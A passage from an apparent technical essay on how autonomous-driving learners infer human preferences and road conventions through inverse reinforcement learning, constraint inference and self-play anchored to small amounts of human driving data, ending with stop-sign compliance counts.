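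Even so, the network seems to have learned a good deal about avoiding crashes. On a separate set of test scenes, without the safety filter, its collision rate was 0.003, compared with 0.005 for a standard hand-written car-following formula and 0.161 for a car that held its speed. The formula also drove much less like a person, with a distance of 4.48 from the human driving, compared with 2.35 for the network. The simulation probably overstates the collision rates of all the planners, because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react.

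Without the safety filter, the car drove 8.8 of 11 miles on the Strip autonomously. The safety driver took over twice because the car did something undesirable, and otherwise only where the test rules required it. With the filter, the car drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles autonomously, and all the takeovers were required by the rules. These distances are too short to show much about crash risk, since even bad drivers rarely crash.

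DriveIRL offers no evidence about which side of the road people prefer, because every trajectory its generator proposes follows the planned route and so keeps to the correct side. If all the candidates have the same value *f* for a feature, exp(wf) multiplies both the numerator of the formula and every term in the denominator, so it cancels. Any weight on keeping right, even a large negative one, therefore fits the data equally well, and the car stays on the right whatever the weight is because the generator proposes only trajectories that do.

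### How much drivers weigh each other's interests

The side of the road is an easy thing to put in by hand. Whether to let someone merge is much harder, because it depends on who is in the other car and what they are about to do. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), try to infer it. They borrow a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*, which describes how someone divides rewards between themselves and another person. In their model, a driver maximizes

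cos(φ) × (own reward) + sin(φ) × (other driver's reward)

The angle φ is the driver's orientation. At 0° she considers only herself, at 45° she gives both drivers equal weight, and at 90° she considers only the other driver. At −45° she is competitive and gains from the other driver's loss. Suppose letting the van in lowers her score by 1 point and raises its driver's score by 3. She lets it in if φ is above about 18°, and otherwise closes the gap.

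*Courteous Autonomous Cars* fitted one weight on courtesy to explain lane changes. Schwarting and colleagues instead estimate an angle for each driver while the drivers interact. Their software first learns the drivers' ordinary rewards by IRL. It then predicts what a driver would do at various angles, compares the predictions with what she does, and updates the estimate as she moves. Because each driver's best move depends on the other's, the software treats the merge as a game and looks for a Nash equilibrium.

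The team tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101 in California. Their baseline predicted each driver's path on the assumption that the other cars would simply stay in their lanes. Relative to this baseline, the error in predicted position fell as follows:

| Model of the drivers | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Game, with everyone selfish | 5% |
| Game, with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 18% |
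| Game, with an angle that changes during the interaction | 25% |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing drivers to care about each other, which suggests that people show something like consideration for others when they merge. But the last step, from 18% to 25%, makes the angle harder to interpret as a preference. In one merge, the driver on the highway appears selfish at first and leaves no room. A few seconds later she drops back and appears generous, then closes the gap once the other car is in and appears selfish again. Her concern for strangers probably didn't change twice in a few seconds. She may have been looking for a convenient moment, or noticed the other car late.

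Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than those already on the highway, a statistically significant difference. That could reflect the situation rather than the people. A driver whose lane is about to end has to push in somewhere, and the same person may be in the through lane tomorrow. Distinguishing kindness from local custom would also require recordings of merges in a place with a different custom.

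One test did have a known answer. In a simulated merge, the other driver's true angle was set to 80°, which is nearly pure altruism. The estimate was inaccurate while the cars were far apart, moved quickly to the true value once the drivers had to negotiate, and drifted away after the merge. So social preferences can only be inferred from moments when they affect what drivers do, which is also why emergencies are so informative about conventions.

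The designers specified by hand how a driver combines her own reward with the other driver's, and they put fixed safety constraints on the self-driving car's planning to keep it from crashing. They inferred how strongly the drivers care about each other.

Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use recordings from the same highway, which cover 45 minutes on a stretch about 640 metres long. To avoid hand-designed features, they train a policy against a neural network that penalises whatever the policy does more often than people do, so the policy learns to behave more like them. This produces realistic traffic for simulators, but the policy has no list of weights that someone could read as preferences. They also found it difficult to give such a general method specific knowledge about driving, so in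 one version they supply it by changing the reward by hand, which still relies on the designers' judgement.

### Inferring limits from German highways

A reward function represents every preference as a trade-off, but some preferences don't feel like trade-offs. A driver may refuse to go below a certain following distance, however much time it would save her. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers such limits, usually by taking the driver's reward as known and finding constraints that would explain why she didn't collect more of it. For example, if nobody drives at 200 kilometres an hour on a clear road, even though they would arrive sooner, a rule may be stopping them.

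The idea is closely related to the rules with unlimited weights, because a penalty too large for anything to outweigh is, in practice, a constraint. A learner of this kind should therefore find both "don't hit anything" and "keep right", if both are available to it, and should again have no way to tell them apart.

Several teams have tested the approach with highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German highways. Germans drive on the right, as Americans do, so combining these recordings with those from Las Vegas and Los Angeles would still not provide data on traffic that drives on the left.

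Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, used about 100 of the recorded trajectories. They specified by hand a reward for reaching the end of the road without a collision. They also chose the two features the missing constraint would depend on, the car's speed and its distance to the vehicle in front. The learner then alternated between two steps. It found the best way to drive under its current guess at the constraint, then tightened that guess wherever its driving differed from the human driving, while keeping the human drivers' average violation of the constraint below a set threshold.

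The learner inferred a following distance that grows with speed. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the gap between the centres of the two cars was about 60 to 80 metres. Near 40 metres per second, it was 125 to 150 metres. Both gaps amount to three or four seconds of travel. Nobody had given the learner this sensible relationship, so it counts as a success at inferring something people do but rarely state.

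The result doesn't show that the method can infer people's desire to avoid collisions, because the reward included collision avoidance from the start. Gaurav and colleagues explain that they fixed the reward because it's hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximizing a reward, or both, and many combinations of the two produce identical driving. Drivers might keep a three-second gap because an instructor taught them to, or because they feel nervous any closer. A taught rule would be partly cultural, while nearly everyone might share the nervousness.

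Another difficulty is that nobody knows the correct constraint for real drivers, so there is no way to measure how close the learner came to it. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by choosing the constraints themselves. They trained artificial drivers to obey a top speed of 40 metres per second and a minimum distance of 20 metres, then used those drivers' behaviour as the demonstrations. The highD recordings supplied only the surrounding traffic.

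The results look less impressive in tests where the true rules are known. Liu and colleagues tested four methods, and the cars trained with them broke the speed rule in 14% to 33% of runs and the distance rule in 19% to 41%. The cars trained with the method that produced the fewest violations drove badly and earned by far the lowest rewards. This was about the easiest version of the problem, because each rule was a single numerical limit and the demonstrating drivers obeyed it. In a separate set of robot-control tasks, violation rates rose significantly when the demonstrators broke the rules some of the time, as people do.

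*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a newer method with fewer violations and higher rewards on the same two highway tasks. The paper describes its demonstrations as human trajectories, but it prepares its data in the same way as Liu and colleagues, so the demonstrations presumably came from artificial drivers too. Better scores on this benchmark mean that a method is better at recovering rules that researchers chose, but they don't show what German drivers care about.

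Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, return to the human drivers in highD. Their method infers rules without being given the drivers' goal. It identifies the combinations of speed, distance and position that occur in the recordings and treats all others as forbidden. It then trains a car under these rules and deletes any rule that the car hardly ever tries to break, because a combination's absence from the recordings suggests a rule only if drivers had something to gain from it.

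The rules that survive are readable, which is rare in this field. The car must travel at a speed between 20.67 and 47.47 (about 74 to 171 kilometres an hour, if the units are metres per second). It must keep at least 18.83, presumably metres, from the cars ahead and behind in its lane, and stay a minimum distance from each edge of the road. Cars trained with these rules crashed and left the road less often than cars trained with a hand-written reward that penalized both. The car learned most of what it needed to avoid a collision from the recordings, through distance features that the designers chose.

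But estimates of the gap German drivers consider acceptable also depend heavily on the method. At the lowest permitted speed, Baert and colleagues' gap of 18.83 metres is less than one second of travel, whereas Gaurav and colleagues inferred three or four seconds from the same collection of recordings. Gaurav and colleagues look for a limit that drivers respect on average, while Baert and colleagues look for one that practically no recorded driver crosses, so the boldest drivers determine it. Baert and colleagues' top speed may simply be that of the fastest car in the data.

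One of the surviving rules is the closest that any of these studies comes to inferring a convention. It forbids the car to stay in the right-hand lane when the lane to its left is empty for a long way in both directions, so the car moves left. Baert and colleagues call it debatable whether this is desirable, since it makes the car prefer the left or middle lane. It is close to the opposite of the German convention, which is to keep right except when overtaking, even if the left lane is empty.

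This probably happened because the highways were busy. Few of the recorded drivers had a long empty lane beside them, so the data contained few examples of anyone staying in the right lane under those conditions, and the learner inferred a rule against it. The check that deletes pointless rules didn't remove this one because the car sometimes drove that way during training. Recordings of the same highways late at night might have corrected the mistake.

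## Learning which side of the road to drive on

A simulation can include both left-hand and right-hand driving, unlike the recordings of American and German traffic. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a small traffic game in *Learning Social Conventions in Markov Games* (2018), the first version of their 2019 paper. The learner in this game already knows what drivers want and only has to learn how the locals drive.

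### Ten cars on a grid

Ten simulated cars start at random points on the edge of a grid. At each step, a car can move in one of four directions or stand still. It receives the location of its goal, but it detects other cars only when they are close. A car that reaches its goal earns 1 point and gets a new goal. It loses 5 points for hitting another car and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The reward has no term for which side of the road a car drives on.

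The cars trained by self-play for 800,000 episodes, or separate rounds of the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to phase in the collision penalty over the first half of training, because otherwise the cars could get stuck avoiding collisions by never moving.

The researchers repeated the training 20 times. In some runs the cars learned to drive on the left, and in others on the right. They then took one car from one run and put it among nine cars from another. It scored well if the group drove on the same side as it did and worse if not, although all the cars had the same reward function and the same amount of practice.

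In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) saw lanes appear in a more detailed simulator with noisy sensors. Their cars gained a point for arriving and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road, with small penalties for jerky or slow driving. At a crossroads, the cars drove as if around a roundabout when there were few of them, but kept to two lanes on the right-hand side when there were eight.

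The cars also learned to use traffic lights, which they perceived only as a number with no assigned meaning. The researchers had to watch the trained cars to learn which number meant "stop". A car that trained alone had no need to obey the lights, and cars that trained in denser traffic ran them less often. On a simulated highway, the faster cars ended up on the right and the slower ones on the left, the reverse of the German arrangement. Self-play can therefore produce conventions that nobody rewarded, but nothing in the process favors the conventions people use.

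### Twenty observations

*Observationally augmented self-play* gives the learner a few glimpses of the society it is about to join. During training, each car tries to maximize

expected reward + λ × Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over observed pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that a local took in it. π(a | s) is the probability that the car's policy would take the same action, and λ sets how much the observations count. The logarithm is zero if the policy is certain to take the local's action and becomes more negative as that action becomes less likely.

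Suppose ten of the observed actions make sense only for someone who drives on the left, and λ is 1, the value the researchers used. A policy that keeps left and gives each of these actions a 99% chance loses about 0.1 points, while one that keeps right and gives each a 1% chance loses about 46. Both policies earn the same from goals and collisions, so the one that keeps left scores higher overall, and it would even if λ were much smaller.

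In the traffic game, 20 observations (two from each of ten cars) were enough to guide a new car to the correct convention. Behavioural cloning on the same 20 observations didn't produce a competent driver.

Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) point out in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* that the number of possible policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of situations. With five actions and only 100 situations, that is about 8 × 10⁶⁹ policies. Observing the right action in 20 of those situations still leaves about 8 × 10⁵⁵ policies that fit. But self-play has already reduced the options to two, so a single observation can decide between them if it comes from a situation where they differ.

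A convention may still be easy to copy, as guessed earlier, even though cloning failed. We can't tell from the scores Lerer and Peysakhovich report whether a cloned car picked the wrong side or just drove badly, but their second game suggests that it drove badly. In that game, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, so there are at least 6,840 incompatible codes. Cloning produced a good speaker, who only has to match three landmarks to three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, who has to understand the symbol and also find the way. A driver is more like the listener, since keeping to the correct side is a small part of knowing how to drive.

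Tucker and colleagues object that pairs of situations and actions are hard to collect. A French driver in England would need to record everything English drivers take into account, from the view in their mirrors to their mental workload, even though she only needs to notice that they stay on the left. Their method adds a large set of actions recorded without the situations that prompted them. It trains a second network to distinguish these actions from the learner's, and trains the learner to produce actions that the second network mistakes for recorded ones. In three tests, none involving traffic, the method at its best needed about half as many pairs as competing methods.

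It still needed a few, because a list of actions can look the same under two conventions. If a camera recorded the position of every car on a two-way street but not its direction of travel, it would show about half the cars on each side in both Paris and London.

### When observations are sure to help

Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove that, in a certain class of games, observations never hurt. The proof covers a simplified method that uses the observations only at the start. The policy begins by copying the locals wherever the data show what they do, and ordinary training follows.

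Some starting policies would lead to the local convention even without observations of local drivers, and the theorem guarantees that they still will when those observations are added. It also guarantees that, in at least one situation, the observations make a starting policy lead to the local convention when it would otherwise have led elsewhere.

The condition is that following a convention becomes more worthwhile as others follow it more consistently. More exactly, if another driver changes some of her actions to match the convention, my best response must still match it everywhere it did before.

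For example, suppose a town has five equally busy streets, and changing sides between them is so awkward that drivers do best to pick one side and stay on it. As in the two-driver game, passing safely scores 1 point and a crash scores −10. An untrained policy keeps left on two of the streets and right on three. Against a driver following this policy, keeping right everywhere averages −3.4 points and keeping left everywhere averages −5.6, so training ends with everyone on the right. If the learner sees a local keep left on one of the other three streets and copies that, the two averages swap and training ends with everyone on the left. Seeing a local keep left on one of the first two streets would not change the result, because the policy already keeps left there.

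The condition fails when a choice becomes less attractive as more people make it. A back street is a good shortcut only while few drivers use it, so a driver who sees many others turning into it has a reason to stay on the main road.

Merging can satisfy the theorem's condition if a rule assigns roles. Without such a rule, it looks like another failure, since pushing in works best when everybody else gives way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the economist Robert Sugden's example of two people who want the same item, where whoever already has it fights for it and the other gives way. The equivalent on a highway would be that cars already in the lane go first. If others reliably follow that rule, following it is also my best reply. But it isn't a convention in Lewis's strict sense, because I would be happier if the others gave way even when it was their turn.

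Observations can also help players learn a convention that self-play almost never finds. In a third game, two players can each collect plants worth 1 point, or they can catch a stag worth 5 points to each of them by reaching it at the same moment. Pairs trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together. Pairs given a moderate number of observations of successful hunters often did.

### Where a convention gets its force

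None of these simulated cars earned anything for keeping left, yet a car surrounded by left-hand drivers has a strong reason to do it. The two-driver game shows how strong. If a share *p* of oncoming drivers keep left and a crash costs *c* points, keeping left beats keeping right by an average of

(1 + c)(2p − 1)

points per meeting. The first factor is the difference between passing safely and crashing, and nearly everyone cares about that. The second measures how one-sided other people's driving is. If they are evenly split, the convention has no force, however much drivers hate crashing. If they all move from left to right, the advantage changes sign although nobody's preferences have changed.

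In this model, people follow the convention because of a preference they share and what other people do, so the model needs no separate reward for following it.

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967. In a referendum twelve years earlier, about 83% of voters had chosen to stay on the left. Some may have preferred the left, while others may only have wanted to avoid the trouble of changing. Drivers switched anyway, and the following Monday had 125 reported traffic accidents, compared with 130 to 198 on previous Mondays. We can't tell from this how much other people's driving influenced them, because the government had also changed the law and spent years preparing the public.

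Several philosophers would call this account incomplete. Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor argue that a convention concerns what people *should* do as well as what they do, and others stress that people punish or reproach those who break it. Lewis anticipated such objections in his book, arguing that conventions tend to become norms because someone who breaks one acts against both his own preferences and other people's. Gilbert responds that this shows only a tendency, and that people could in theory follow a convention without treating it as a norm.

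The disagreement matters most when nobody else is around. Pal and colleagues' lone car had no reason to stop at a red light, but many people will wait at one at three in the morning with no other car in sight. They may be worried about a fine or a car they haven't seen, or they may think they ought to stop. Of these reasons, only the risk of an unseen car applied to the simulated cars.

### Right at home, wrong abroad

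An IRL method that learns a large weight on "keeps right" from American traffic will predict American driving well, but it will wrongly predict that British drivers keep right. A car that acted on that weight in Britain would drive towards oncoming traffic. If it put even more weight on avoiding collisions, it would keep swerving out of the way and then moving back to the right.

The alternative is to infer rewards while modelling how people respond to each other. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) propose a way to recover a reward function when each player has to anticipate the others' actions. A learner using this method could explain American driving by drivers' wish to pass each other safely and their expectation that others will keep right, and it would only have to update the expectation in Britain.

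But observing a single convention doesn't force the learner to that explanation. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that watching one equilibrium reveals only that nobody would gain by leaving it alone. It says nothing about what the players would earn if they all did something else. A learner that has seen only British traffic could therefore infer these payoffs:

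| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **A keeps right** | −10, −10 | −20, −20 |

Only the bottom-right cell is wrong, and British drivers provide no evidence about it because they never all keep right. With these payoffs, keeping left is better even when everyone else keeps right. So the learner would predict British driving perfectly but expect a Briton in France to stay on the left.

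Freihaut and Ramponi suggest modelling players as if they valued some randomness in their own choices, which they say leaves a game with only one equilibrium. This seems a poor fit for choosing a side of the road. If swapping left and right doesn't change the game, it can't change the only equilibrium either, so each driver would choose each side half the time. To explain why the British all keep left, a model with one equilibrium would have to include a preference for the left itself.

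A designer could instead tell the learner that passing on the right has the same value as passing on the left. The learner could then infer from one country's traffic that the opposite convention would also work, but that knowledge would come from the designer.

Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid the problem by giving the learner the whole reward function, including the 5-point penalty for hitting another car. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a learner would discover that people dislike collisions. But it counts against the idea that conventions themselves make learners fail, because the convention was the only thing the learner learned from the locals, and it needed very little data to do so.

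The method also assumes that local drivers have settled into a stable equilibrium, as the nine other cars had by the end of their training. Real drivers misjudge gaps and disagree about who should yield, so their recorded behavior may not be an equilibrium of the game the engineers specified. Self-play could then converge on behavior that no real driver shows. Twenty observations also may not be enough outside a grid with two conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues have since tried a similar combination of self-play and observations on recordings of real traffic.

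## How much human driving data self-play needs

Twenty observations were enough for a car on a small grid to learn which side to drive on. A car on a real street also has to learn how fast people drive, how closely they follow and who waits at a junction. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much recorded human driving a self-play policy needs to fit in with people, and found that about half an hour makes a large difference.

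### Driving without any human data

Self-play policies can become very safe without observing any human driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called GIGAFLOW, in which a policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of itself in under ten days. When the engineers set every car to put safety first, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The policy also learned to take turns when two lanes merged, although the reward had no term for merging.

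GIGAFLOW's reward did include several rules of human driving, though. Besides reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, it covered keeping to the centre of the lane, pointing along it, red lights, stop signs and harsh acceleration. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and call such reward engineering labour-intensive and brittle. (Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers.)

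The engineers also specified which side of the road to drive on, because GIGAFLOW's maps mark the lanes and its reward favours driving along them. During training, the simulator randomly flipped and mirrored the maps, so the cars presumably practised on both left-hand and right-hand roads. Without further training, the policy beat the previous best score on nuPlan, a benchmark that includes both left-driving and right-driving places. The policy could follow the lanes on the map, so it didn't need to learn the local convention from human drivers.

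The policy for Tartu did not learn to follow a right-of-way rule that was missing from its reward. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither changed speed. None of the cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, although it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the lines had almost no effect on which car went first.

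They treated pedestrians much the same way. The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15%.

Adding a rule to the reward doesn't always fix this. The Tartu team penalized cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In some of the CARLA tests, the policy drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Yielding is even harder to reward. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human data, as Cornelisse and colleagues do.

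### Keeping the policy close to a copied driver

Cornelisse and colleagues train their policy in two steps. First, they use behavioural cloning to copy a small amount of human driving. Thirty minutes of it consists of 200 clips of nine seconds each. They then freeze the copy, which they call the *anchor*, and train a new policy from scratch by self-play. The new policy minimizes

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ × E[ D_KL( τ(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o) ) ]

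Here *o* is what a car observes, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy's neural network. π_θ(· | o) is the probability the policy gives each possible action, and τ(· | o) is the anchor's probability for each action given the same observation.

L_PPO is the loss from proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reducing it makes the policy earn more reward. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road.

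D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the anchor's:

D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) × ln( τ(a) / π(a) )

The sum runs over all actions *a* and is zero when the two lists agree. E is an average over the situations the cars encounter during self-play, and λ sets how much the divergence counts. The researchers used λ = 0.075.

Suppose a car reaches a junction as another approaches, and the anchor waits 90% of the time. A policy that waits 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.04, while one that waits 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.82. After multiplying by λ, the penalties are about 0.003 and 0.29. The policy can therefore wait somewhat less often than the anchor with almost no penalty, but the penalty is much larger if it almost never does what the anchor usually does.

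The same penalty can settle a pure convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. If both sides earn the same reward, even a small λ breaks the tie in favor of the anchor's side. When the anchor keeps right 99% of the time, a policy that keeps left 99% of the time receives a penalty of about 0.34 at every moment, while a policy that keeps right as often as the anchor receives none.

This is close to the method that worked on the grid, where the learner gained points for giving a high probability to the actions it had observed. The grid method applied only to the recorded situations, but the anchor estimates what a person would do in any situation the simulated cars reach. Half an hour of recordings can therefore guide 20 billion steps of practice, or about 63 years of driving.

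The anchor's guesses don't have to be very good. When the 30-minute anchor drives one car among recorded traffic, it reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road only 37% of the time. The policy trained with that anchor succeeds 97% of the time in the same test. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with anchors trained on far more driving. Its weakest anchor scored only 0.64 on a measure of how human its driving looked, but the policy trained with that anchor scored 0.73, about the same as policies trained with stronger anchors.

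### What half an hour changed

The main test used 10,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset that were not used to train the policies. In each scene, the policy drove one car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as at-fault if the policy's car was moving towards the other road user and that road user was in front of it.

Cornelisse and colleagues compared their policies with SMART, a model that learns from recordings to predict each road user's next movement. SMART is trained by imitation, so its training includes no reward for avoiding crashes.

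| Training | Human driving copied | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 3 hours | 6.9% | 4.5% |
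| Imitation | 30 hours | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made no clear difference. However, the policies anchored to human data left the road about twice as often as the policy without an anchor. The combined rate of at-fault collisions and road departures therefore fell less, from 2.7% to 2.1% with 30 minutes of data.

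The crashes that remained with an anchor were also milder. Without human data, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely. With an anchor, 2.0% did, or about one crash. But the change in speed measures the danger to people in the car, not to pedestrians. By the paper's formula, a 1,500-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second changes speed by only about half a metre per second, so the crash would count as minor.

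Much of the change in driving style was in pace. Cars trained by self-play alone finished their drives in 38 steps (3.8 seconds) on average, while cars trained with an anchor took 64 steps. The training method favors speed because it discounts later rewards by 1% per step. A point earned after 38 steps is worth 0.68 at the start of the drive, and one earned after 64 steps is worth 0.53. This preference for speed was unintended, and copying people partly corrected it.

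Cars with an anchor also stayed closer to the recorded human path. Their average error along the direction of travel was 5.6 metres, compared with 13.3 metres for self-play alone. Sideways errors were smaller, at 1.3 metres with an anchor and 2.4 metres without. Cornelisse and colleagues describe videos in which the cars with an anchor keep longer following distances, cut in less and yield at intersections.

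It's hard to tell which of these habits are conventions. Either custom or fear of a crash could explain a following distance, as with the gaps drivers keep on German highways, and the anchor copies the distance either way. So the experiment shows that a policy can learn human driving habits from very little data, but not that it learns their purpose.

None of the measures that Cornelisse and colleagues report counts how often a car drove on the wrong side of the road, so their results don't show whether the cars learned which side to drive on. Each car also starts where a real road user was and heads for where that road user ended up a few seconds later, so even the policy without an anchor usually starts on the correct side, facing the correct way.

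### Where the aversion to crashing comes from

Imitation produced the most human-like movement. The 52-day imitation model scored 0.755 on a realism measure that compares simulated speeds, accelerations and distances with recorded ones, while self-play scored 0.725 with an anchor and 0.680 without one. But the imitation model had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the policy with a 30-minute anchor. When the imitation model drove all the cars in a scene, 6.1% of them collided, compared with 0.2% when the anchored policy did.

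The realism score has flaws. Chang and colleagues show a case where the recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated car carried straight on. The simulated car stayed on the road but got a low score for its position on the map. When sensor errors make a recorded car appear to crash, the score is higher if the simulated car repeats the crash.

Still, the comparison matters for the claim that learners recover shared preferences and fail on conventions. Imitation is the only method in the table that had to learn to avoid collisions entirely from human driving, and it learned slowly. Ten times as much data roughly halved its at-fault collisions at first, and the gains then became smaller. The self-play policies avoided collisions because the engineers had included a collision penalty in the reward. They learned their driving style from human data, and half an hour of it was enough.

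This result is nearly the opposite of what the claim predicts, but it doesn't refute the claim. It shows that careful driving is hard to copy, not that a learner would fail to infer that people dislike crashes, because no method in this comparison is designed to infer what drivers want.

An earlier version of the experiment came closer to testing this. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) gave their cars a point for reaching the goal and no penalty for collisions. They left safe distances and road rules out of the reward so that the cars could learn them from the 30 minutes of human driving. But the simulator removed any car that crashed, so the cars still had to avoid crashing before the goal to earn the point.

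The results show how well that preference works for a driver who doesn't know how other people drive. The table gives collision rates in 10,000 new scenes. These rates aren't comparable with the later figures, partly because the table includes collisions that weren't the car's fault.

| Training | All cars run the same policy | Other cars replay recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% |
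| Self-play with human data | 6.4% | 14.7% |

The cars in the top row had the same reason to avoid crashing in both tests, but they crashed three times as often among recorded drivers. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that a car trained among copies of itself may drive closer to others than people would find comfortable. It has learned to rely on reactions that real drivers don't have. (The recordings can't react at all, which makes the gap look larger than it would be on a road.)

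With human data, the gap between the two tests shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 8. The data helped mostly where the car met drivers who behaved differently from it. So avoiding collisions depends partly on having learned driving conventions, and a car can crash because it predicts that the wrong driver will give way, no matter how large its penalty for crashing. An engineer who sees only the crash rate could easily conclude that the car gives too little weight to safety.

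Chang and colleagues provide a little evidence that an anchor can replace a shared preference. When they removed the reward for reaching the goal but kept the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, the realism score rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.74. The cars presumably kept moving because the anchor did, since people on the road are nearly always going somewhere. But the comparison measured realism, not safety, so we can't tell from it whether an anchor could also replace the collision penalty.

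### Recordings that cannot brake

Recorded drivers follow their original paths even if a new car is in the way, which makes caution look worse than it is. With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell to 0.7%, but collisions that were not the car's fault rose from about 0.6% to 1.3%, probably because recorded cars hit cars waiting at junctions when real drivers would have braked. Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies trained directly among recorded cars had even fewer at-fault collisions with them (0.2% to 0.3%), but did worse when the other cars ran the same policy.

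They then picked the 200 test scenes in which the paths of the recording car and other road users crossed most often. In these scenes, the policies with 30 minutes to 30 hours of human data had at-fault collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of drives, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone. The 52-day imitation model had them in 2.7% of drives, so on this measure the policies don't keep the same lead over imitation as before, although the paper states that they do. The imitation model did complete far fewer drives safely, 43% compared with at least 93% for the policies.

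In another test on the same 200 scenes, the surrounding cars could brake, following a standard formula that keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. Self-play alone had at-fault collisions in 3.8% of drives. A 30-minute anchor reduced this to 2.8%, but a 3-hour anchor reduced it only to 3.6%, a change well within the margin of error. The benefit of human data is therefore much less certain when the other cars react, although people weren't driving those cars.

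The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of the human data. The self-play cars trained in up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which supplied the street layouts and each car's starting position and destination. This information matters a lot, although Cornelisse and colleagues count it as easily obtained background information. A policy trained with the same 30-minute anchor but only 10 scenes had at-fault collisions in 34.6% of drives on the hard set.

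The policies could not learn some rules, however much driving the anchor copied. The cars receive the positions of lanes, road lines, road edges and nearby road users, but no information about traffic lights or stop signs. A policy might still stop because the car ahead has stopped, but on an empty road it cannot tell a red light from a green one. IRL has the same problem when a feature is missing.

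The anchor copies only the driving of the sensor-equipped car that made the Waymo recordings. That car's path is the cleanest in the data, and Cornelisse and colleagues add that they have no guarantee about how well the surrounding people drove. They state that an expert drove the car manually, citing the paper that introduced the dataset. If software drove in some of the clips, the anchor would partly copy a machine. If their account is right, the anchor learned from expert drivers in American cities, who may be more careful than the people around them. Such drivers are probably a good choice for building a safe car, but a poor sample for learning what ordinary drivers care about.

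*TerraZero* (2026) raises a different objection, this one to the 2024 method. It argues that penalizing departures from human driving ties the policy to the recordings when it could explore better ways to drive. The results partly counter this, since the trained policies drive much better than their anchors. In the 2024 study, replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for the policies trained with the human data.

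But leaving the road also kept those cars from reaching their goal, so the reward discouraged them from copying that part of the recordings. If the recorded drivers habitually broke the speed limit, nothing in the reward would discourage speeding, and the anchor would pull the policy towards it.

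## Rolling stops, speeding and what drivers say they want

Many drivers habitually speed, and even more roll through stop signs. A learner that copies them faithfully will do both. Whether it has learned what people want depends on whether drivers would endorse their own behavior.

### How often drivers break the rules

For NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*, reporters filmed five junctions with stop signs and recorded more than 2,300 vehicles in five hours. Roughly 24% stopped fully, nearly 71% rolled through, and 5.5% didn't stop at all, including what appeared to be a state police car.

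Bicycle Colorado, a cycling group, found higher compliance. Its *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* reports that 44.5% of vehicles didn't stop properly. Its *Driver Behavior Study* says the group watched 37 stop signs at sites where local people had raised safety concerns. Neither count comes from a random sample of junctions, and Bicycle Colorado worked with a supplier of AI traffic cameras, which has an interest in finding violations.

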